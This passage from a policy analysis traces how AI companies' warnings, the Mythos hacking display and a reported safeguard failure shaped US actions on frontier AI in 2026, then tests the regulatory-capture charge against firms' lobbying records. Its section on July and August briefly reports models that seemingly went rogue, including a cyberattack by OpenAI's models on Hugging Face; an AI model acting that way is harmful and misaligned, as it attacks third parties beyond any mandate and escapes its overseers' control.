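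The third check complicates the case. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports a separate plan that would require the Pentagon to test the security of models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' two sources said this framework was already being developed before Mythos came out. If so, some officials were worried about the security of AI models before Anthropic gave the public a reason to be. But this is one anonymous person's account, and it concerns models that governments use themselves. It is much more ordinary for a government to inspect software it buys than to inspect products before the public can have them.

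Frazier and Rozenshtein also point out that the planned executive order extended existing agreements under which the Commerce Department tested developers' models before release. Those agreements are weaker evidence of an earlier plan than they seem, since the department announced the ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, four weeks after Mythos. But the idea was older. The Biden White House had obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from leading developers in 2023, so Trump's officials had a precedent to follow once they wanted testing too.

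By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also roughly matched Mythos in some hacking tests, so officials could no longer treat the problem as one company's unusual model. Without Anthropic's announcement, GPT-5.5 might have caused a similar alarm a few weeks later, though OpenAI would probably have introduced it with less drama. Anthropic's display may therefore have brought the government's response forward by weeks or months.

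### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying there. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

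Reports differ on what changed Trump's mind. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, called Trump that morning without telling other officials and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign that also involved Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several of the chief executives could not attend. Lennett says Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", but Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the remark to an unnamed source describing Trump's reasons.

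AI companies did not appear to want the same thing in this episode. People at the leading developers had told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid harsher measures, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing AI developers, reportedly lobbied against the result. Some of the pressure for regulation also came from outside the industry. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had sent him a letter urging him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. They distrusted Silicon Valley, so its marketing probably did not prompt their letter.

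### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version in private twelve days later. The Federal Register published it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. It required agencies to strengthen their networks, hire more security specialists and set up a clearinghouse with the industry to find and patch software flaws. It also required the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

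Section 3 deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified set of tests of a model's hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
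- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can choose those partners together with the government, so that they can start protecting critical infrastructure early.

The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it does not follow Hassett's comparison with drugs. The cancelled draft had contained the same disclaimer, but allowed the government up to 90 days of access. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

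The difference between 90 and 30 days is large when companies release models quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a policy analyst, Neil Chilson, who counted six releases in one recent three-month period. If developers submitted every model at that rate and the government used its full time, the average number under review at once would be:

(6 models ÷ 90 days) × 90 days = 6 models under the draft

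(6 models ÷ 90 days) × 30 days = 2 models under the signed order

According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the 30 days run until the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have it to themselves. Many reports wrongly described the 30 days as a limit on how long the public waits.

The order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic, but its contents are further evidence of the display's influence. Its definition of a dangerous model centres on hacking, the ability Anthropic had just demonstrated, rather than on biological weapons, lost jobs or machines escaping human control, which AI companies had also warned about. Its arrangement for giving chosen organisations early access to a model so they can protect important systems closely resembles Project Glasswing. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI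 and cybersecurity order* (2026) also traces the May draft to concern about systems such as Mythos. Together with the timing and Hassett's remarks, this evidence makes it very likely that the Mythos launch helped to produce the order. It is harder to say whether the public announcement or the private briefings had more influence.

A more basic objection is that the order may not be regulation. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's view that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a fiction. Just Security's essay argues that the order continues Trump's usual way of governing, through executive discretion and deals with powerful companies. It adds that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorising it, so the clause ruling out licensing conceded very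 little.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, thought the order was more important than its critics believed. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because nearly the same document came back and the fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory remained. Events over the next five weeks gave that fear some support.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

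On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the ban was so broad that it had to switch off both models for everyone.

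Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a failure in Fable 5's safeguards. One senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to Anthropic denied this, saying that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

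The immediate cause of the directive was the reported failure of the safeguards, not the Mythos display. The government had known about Mythos for more than two months and had let Anthropic supply it to chosen organisations. It had also let Fable 5 go on sale, and acted three days later, when it had new information about the safeguards. Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to those that worried the government. GPT-5.5 faced no export controls, which suggests that an alarming capability alone was not enough to trigger a ban.

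The display still contributed indirectly. A failed safeguard frightens officials only if they believe it was containing something dangerous, and Anthropic had spent two months telling the public that it was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote of the company that "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." The directive's scope fits his argument, since it also covered Mythos 5, although the reported failure concerned Fable 5. Kahn calls the directive unprecedented, so other companies' safeguard failures had evidently not led to the same response. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

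Politics may also have influenced the directive. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic specifically or "extreme national-security hawkery". Fox Business reports that the government had told Anthropic in advance that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. If the administration wanted to show that its voluntary system had real consequences, it had a reason to act severely, whatever it thought of the company.

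The ban lasted 18 days. In its last week the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic offered in its announcement that day to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for rating and responding to safeguard failures. Early access had been voluntary on 2 June, but Anthropic promised it by the end of the month, after the ban on its two best models.

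### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model is a useful comparison because the government stepped in before its launch. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but Altman told his staff that the company had made clear this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

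Axios' source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Officials had learned this from a private preview, so they did not need a frightening announcement to act. This supports the view that capabilities drive regulation and that displays are only one way in which governments learn about them. But the phrase "Mythos-like" suggests that, because of what happened in April, officials now used Mythos as the standard for identifying dangerous models.

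The safeguard failure may have affected OpenAI too. The company was already working with the administration on the release before the ban on Anthropic's models, but officials asked it to limit the launch after the ban, when they had just seen a public release go wrong. The available reports don't show whether they would have asked for the same thing a month earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", Axios reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. The order stated that nothing in Section 3 authorised compulsory clearance. Within six weeks of the order's signing, the two best-known American developers had each kept a leading model from most customers until the government was satisfied. One did so under an export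 ban and the other at the White House's request, though neither formally needed a licence.

### July and August

On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links the meeting to incidents in which advanced models seemingly went rogue. The best known was in July, when OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

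An incident of this kind is not a display, since no company would choose to advertise that its models had attacked another firm. It is also a good reason to want rules. But the incidents aren't needed to explain the date of the meeting, because the June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. The incidents could have changed what the framework requires, but outsiders can't check whether they did. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the result of the meeting is again a voluntary framework.

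From July onwards, the effect of displays is much harder to isolate because anyone who called for regulation in the autumn could cite Mythos, the Hugging Face attack, or both.

### "HOAX"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and government oversight. His reasons were AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. If alarming statements by AI companies reliably produced regulation, they should have been most effective that week, because competitors who rarely agree were asking for it together.

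Trump answered on 14 September in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Although he denied the danger, he also took credit that day for restraining it, boasting that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

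Vance was milder. He told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but he did not say what hidden aim he suspected. IANS reports in *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) that he also acknowledged that AI carries risks, and said that he wants to "regulate smartly" and would like Congress and the White House to agree on the rules. Stan reports in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

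By this point, the suspicion that companies use fear to get favourable rules had become an argument against having any rules. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as adding his own grievances to his Silicon Valley allies' existing story that somebody had manufactured the panic. Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the election season and competition from open-source AI. A company that hoped to gain regulation by frightening people would have found that Trump, the most powerful person in its audience, took the fear as proof of a trick.

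One explanation for Washington's very different responses in May and September is that Mythos was a demonstration, while Amodei's essay was an argument. Officials could see flaws in software that their own agencies used, and the proposed remedy, early access for defenders, placed little burden on the industry. In September, the companies were asking the government to help slow down a technology that Trump credited with much of the country's economic growth, shortly before the midterm elections. The contrast suggests that showing officials a specific weakness works better than telling them about a general danger, but it rests on two cases, and Trump had also balked in May.

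### The accord, and then nothing binding

Fifteen days after the "HOAX" posts, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies each promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the accord's text, quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase CBS News used in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

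The companies' warnings probably had some influence here, but public opinion is at least as good an explanation. Rugaber and colleagues write that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and that supporters of both parties had opposed local data centres. A self-enforced accord suited a president who wanted to calm voters without imposing regulation. Amodei, standing beside the president, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

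On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, which asked Congress for measures including mandatory risk assessments and a power to block unsafe releases. Altman and Brockman also called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) sum up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

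A House subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on what frontier models meant for cybersecurity two days after Trump signed the June order. Around the same time, Representative Lori Trahan noted that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems, and that no agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quotes her in arguing that doing nothing had become politically impossible. Six months later, the federal government had taken several steps, but Congress had not passed the law she wanted. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) had described federal policy at the end of June as a patchwork of executive orders, a national security memorandum and export-control directives, with no overarching rules. The September accord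 added another voluntary measure to that patchwork.

That memorandum, which the White House issued on 5 June, made it federal policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". In the same week, officials responded to powerful models by asking to see them earlier and by planning to use them more.

### Europe and the United Nations

Most of the binding rules elsewhere are older than Mythos. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Levi and colleagues contrast these mandatory duties, which carry significant penalties, with the comparatively light American approach. The Mythos display came two years after the EU passed its law, and also after California's SB 53 of 2025, so it cannot have caused either. Earlier displays might have influenced both, but so might ordinary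 worries about discrimination, privacy and consumer safety, which European legislators were discussing well before ChatGPT.

The United Nations had also acted before Mythos. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a series of talks between governments, but neither can impose rules on a country or a company. In Britain, AISI tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed the idea on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

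## Testing whether the rules would favour the companies that ask for them

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", an idea that economists usually trace to George Stigler of the University of Chicago. Stigler (1971) asked who gains from a regulation and who bears the burden, and he thought that the regulated industry usually gains. The same question applies to the rules AI companies have requested and the ones they have fought.

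### Stigler's theory and its limits

Stigler treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries try to buy. Only the state may force people to do things, so an industry can profit if the state uses that power on its behalf. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, list four things he thought firms want from the state: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hinder substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Firms tend to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. In return, firms offer campaign contributions and jobs for political allies. They have far more at stake than any single voter, who loses too little from a bad rule to study it.

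One of Stigler's examples was trucking. American states limited the weight of trucks in the 1930s, and he found stricter limits where railway freight journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. He took this as a sign that the railways had influenced the limits. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long freight journeys may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. The pattern could therefore have come from lobbying or from sensible safety rules. They also criticise Stigler for assuming that a rule which helps an industry must harm the public, when it may help both.

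Stigler wrote in his best-known sentence that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In the sentence before it, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he acknowledged that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. ProMarket (2021) argues that his theory does not easily explain why new regulation begins, since industries so often oppose it. This makes the theory less useful for AI in the United States, where Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

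Later scholars widened the idea. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Both conditions are required, so a good law that a company helped to write isn't capture. Under this definition, an industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them altogether.

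AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture in either direction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and the gap between what those companies know and what regulators know. Officials who recognise that they know too little turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often exploited existing rules.

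### What a compliance cost does to a small rival

Suppose a law makes every AI developer hire auditors and write safety reports, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion and another with $20 million, the burden is:

$5 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.01%

$5 million ÷ $20 million = 25%

A law that cost every company $5 million might force a small company to close, while a large one would barely notice the expense. A large company could therefore want the law even if it were useless, because it could get rid of competitors.

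A size threshold changes this. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. If the imaginary law did the same, the burdens would be:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Burden if everyone must comply | Burden with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

The smallest company now has a slight advantage over the largest. A company that has just crossed the threshold bears the heaviest relative burden, but 1% of revenue is unlikely to ruin it.

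Rules with an exemption could still favour large companies. Banks and other cautious customers might insist on audited models even from exempt developers. Penalties can also favour large companies. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of revenue, whereas a fine of 1% of revenue would be $500 million.

Open-weight developers above the threshold have a different problem, because they can't recall copies of a model once they have published its weights. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off if the government orders the model withdrawn. A rule that allowed such orders could therefore shut out open-weight models even if the paperwork cost little.

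### Two charges that point opposite ways

Supporters of open-source AI have long made the same accusation as Sacks. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Fortune (2024) reported a similar worry in the debate over California's first frontier AI bill, that regulation would serve a few developers such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at the expense of competition.

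The philosopher Shannon Vallor, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute argue nearly the opposite, that alarm keeps regulators away or occupies them with distant dangers while companies avoid responsibility for present ones. An official who believes that a model is almost beyond human understanding may leave its oversight to the people who built it, and one preparing for machines to escape human control may have little time for privacy, discrimination or working conditions.

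We would expect loud warnings under either charge, so the warnings can't show which is right. The charges differ on what a company does when a legislature drafts a bill. A company that wants to shut out rivals should support binding rules, resist exemptions for small developers and seek limits on open-weight models. A company that wants to keep regulators away should oppose the bill or try to weaken its enforcement. It might recommend voluntary promises instead, or leaving the matter to a different legislature that is unlikely to act.

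An AI company may support binding rules because it sincerely fears its own technology or because it wants to shut out competitors. The motive can differ between companies and change over time, so support alone doesn't show that a company wants to shut anyone out. The details of the rules, especially whom they exempt, are better evidence.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried more about weak rules than excessive ones. The 17 interviews were with people in government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One economist said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already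 kept small companies out. Another interviewee thought that developers weren't seeking such barriers because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business, a reason that no longer applies.

A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it has no new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

More recent evidence also favours the second charge. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. Fear of AI itself was not among them. The study shows what journalists reported and how the researchers classified it, and they say it doesn't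 measure how much capture occurs.

### What the companies did about state laws

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a good test because it would have imposed real duties. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans and test for catastrophic risks. Any large company that wanted rules too expensive for small competitors could have supported the bill, though its cost threshold would have exempted most small developers.

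Most of the large companies opposed the bill. The Markup (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about it, and that opponents warned that compliance costs could cripple startups. Companies that supposedly wanted to burden small competitors were therefore citing that burden as a reason to reject the bill. Opponents also complained that the thresholds were arbitrary and might shift.

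OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported some of the bill's aims but that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by frontier models. It warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and praised voluntary commitments and a separate bill backing the federal AI Safety Institute. The argument has some merit, since federal agencies know more about biological and nuclear weapons than California's do. But Congress had no comparable law close to passage, so in practice OpenAI was recommending a regulator that didn't exist. According to The Decoder, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in an open letter that Altman had publicly supported regulation before.

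Anthropic took a middle position. The Nation (2024) reports that it asked Wiener to move away from enforcing the rules before any harm had occurred, and that a researcher at a top AI company said safety colleagues were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener then amended the bill, replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropping a proposed state regulator. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the harms, but he vetoed the bill in September 2024. Anthropic's support for the amended bill is hard to explain as an attempt to control a regulator, because the bill no longer created one, or as an attempt to avoid rules, because the company had no need to speak up.

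SB 53, the 2025 successor, mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that these requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also praised the exemptions for startups. Wiener's office also described the bill as a way to turn voluntary promises into law and establish "a level playing field" (California State Senate).

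The staffer's theory fits this case well. Anthropic would have had few new costs, and a competitor that published less would have had to do more. But the competitors were other very large companies, not startups, and OpenAI and Google already published similar documents, so any advantage over them was probably small. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

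The table gives a wider comparison, using the positions recorded by November 2025 in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The institute campaigns for strict AI rules, so it isn't neutral, but the original letters and endorsements support many of the entries. New York's RAISE Act is a transparency law similar to SB 53. Federal pre-emption means that a national law or policy overrides state ones.

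| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position, but urged California to align with federal rules | None recorded | Supported |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | Called for federal leadership |
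| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through affiliated groups | Supported |

OpenAI's record up to that date supports the charge that it tried to avoid regulation more than the charge that it tried to use regulation to shut out rivals. The institute also reports that OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2023 to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict duties. Altman signed the statement on extinction risk the same year. He could have believed both that AI was dangerous and that this law was bad, but a company that wanted heavy rules as a barrier to competitors would probably not have asked for lighter ones.

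Google also fits the pattern. It argued that Europe should regulate the uses of AI rather than general-purpose models, which would have moved much of the burden from developers to their customers. Meta fits neither charge very well, since it lobbied against the rules without regularly frightening people about AI, so companies evidently don't need to raise alarm to resist regulation.

Sacks's charge fits Anthropic best because it is the only one of the four that repeatedly asked for binding rules, though its position on pre-emption became less clear in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level", which the institute considers a departure from the company's earlier support for state laws. But Anthropic also said that AI development would continue before Washington reached agreement. The institute had found no Anthropic position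 on RAISE by November 2025, though Amodei later listed it among the laws the company had helped to pass.

Exemptions can also result from lobbying. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to weaken Europe's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced ones. The institute says Meta was among those asking for an open-source exemption. A threshold that protects small competitors can also exempt a large company that arranges to fall below it.

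### Lobbying and election money

Companies' public positions may be misleading. Wei and colleagues found that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. Their interviewees said that trade associations generally opposed any rules for general-purpose AI, so a company can stay silent about a bill while a trade association it funds opposes the bill. According to a count they cite, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

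OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that talked most about catastrophe, spent less on lobbying in 2024 than Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent more than $20 million and Alphabet more than $10 million, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. The totals for Meta and Alphabet overstate their spending on AI because they include lobbying on antitrust, privacy and other issues.

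The 2026 elections brought in much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to committees of its own. Birhane and colleagues describe Leading the Future and Meta's committees as a single committee, but they were separate. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

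These are early pledges, not final spending, but Leading the Future alone began with at least five times Anthropic's gift. If the industry as a whole were using fear to obtain regulation, most of its election money should have gone to candidates who wanted regulation. Brockman's contribution is personal, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI opposes strict state laws, but it would be strange for the president of a company that wanted such laws to help fund a campaign against them.

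Anthropic's spending is consistent with Sacks's charge, but also with Anthropic sincerely holding its view and having the money to promote it. We need to look at what it wants the law to contain to tell which explanation is right.

### What Amodei asked for

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and that Mythos had shown models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal goes much further than the voluntary testing in Trump's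 June order.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying proposals, says whom the rules would bind. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

- It has trained a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so it would catch more models, but the second condition excludes small companies. A startup with no revenue would qualify only if it spent over $1 billion on research. The imaginary $5 million compliance cost would then add at most:

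$5 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.5%

The rules Anthropic wants would not shut out small rivals through compliance costs. It also wants fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, which would hurt large companies far more than the capped fines in SB 53.

The proposals could also favour Anthropic by hindering open-weight competitors. A power to reverse releases is hard to apply to open-weight models, as explained above, and Anthropic doesn't sell such models. Amodei also wants the United States to tighten export controls on advanced chips, which are needed by the Chinese companies behind several leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi. Hindering substitute products is one of the four things Stigler thought industries want, so this is the strongest support in the June essay for Sacks's charge. Amodei's stated reason for the controls is that authoritarian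 governments could use powerful AI for war and repression. Many people with no shares in Anthropic hold the same view, and the controls could both reduce that risk and help Anthropic commercially.

A power to block releases could also hurt Anthropic, which had to take its best models offline in June under an export-control directive. Anthropic might still prefer such a law to its present situation, because Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and include protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". No company had more recent experience of unpredictable treatment by the administration. Wanting such protection is a selfish reason to support regulation, but it would also help Anthropic's competitors.

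The four dangers leave out discrimination, privacy and copyright, which gives some support to the charge that alarm distracts from present harms. But Anthropic would let states keep regulating child safety, consumer protection and other matters outside the federal law. It also says Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only with a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. A company trying to escape ordinary regulation would probably have asked for broader pre-emption. In his essay, Amodei also discusses job losses and government surveillance, and suggests taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

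By September, Amodei wanted development itself to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

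The second step most resembles Stigler's theory, because if no company may advance faster than an agreed rate, the leading company is likely to stay ahead. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Yet slowing down would be expensive for Anthropic, which owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers whether or not its revenue grows. Developers outside the agreement could also catch up.

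*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. These steps commit Anthropic to some of the burden of compliance before any law exists, but they would also leave it with less to change than its competitors if Congress adopted the plan.

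### Who would judge compliance

The most detailed criticism of the September essay is *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) by Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that the plan "amounts to a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since the government would require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He adds that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

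Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators are unlikely to be independent of the companies they evaluate. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that if AI evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before its collapse in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei named as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke.

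Anthropic's June proposals had already dealt with part of this. The Decoder reports that under the framework, each developer would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days. These rules are closer to bank supervision than to Enron. Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is too strong, given these rules and Amodei's request that the government have the power to block his company's products.

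But the assignment system has not been put into practice. The arrangement Anthropic adopted in the autumn was voluntary, so Karpf's questions about pay, independence and authority fully apply to it. The June essay also leaves open whether a government agency or private organisations would do the testing. Private testers would need government authorisation and inspection, but they might still compete for the developers' goodwill. This is harder to prevent because the field is small and evaluators and developers know one another.

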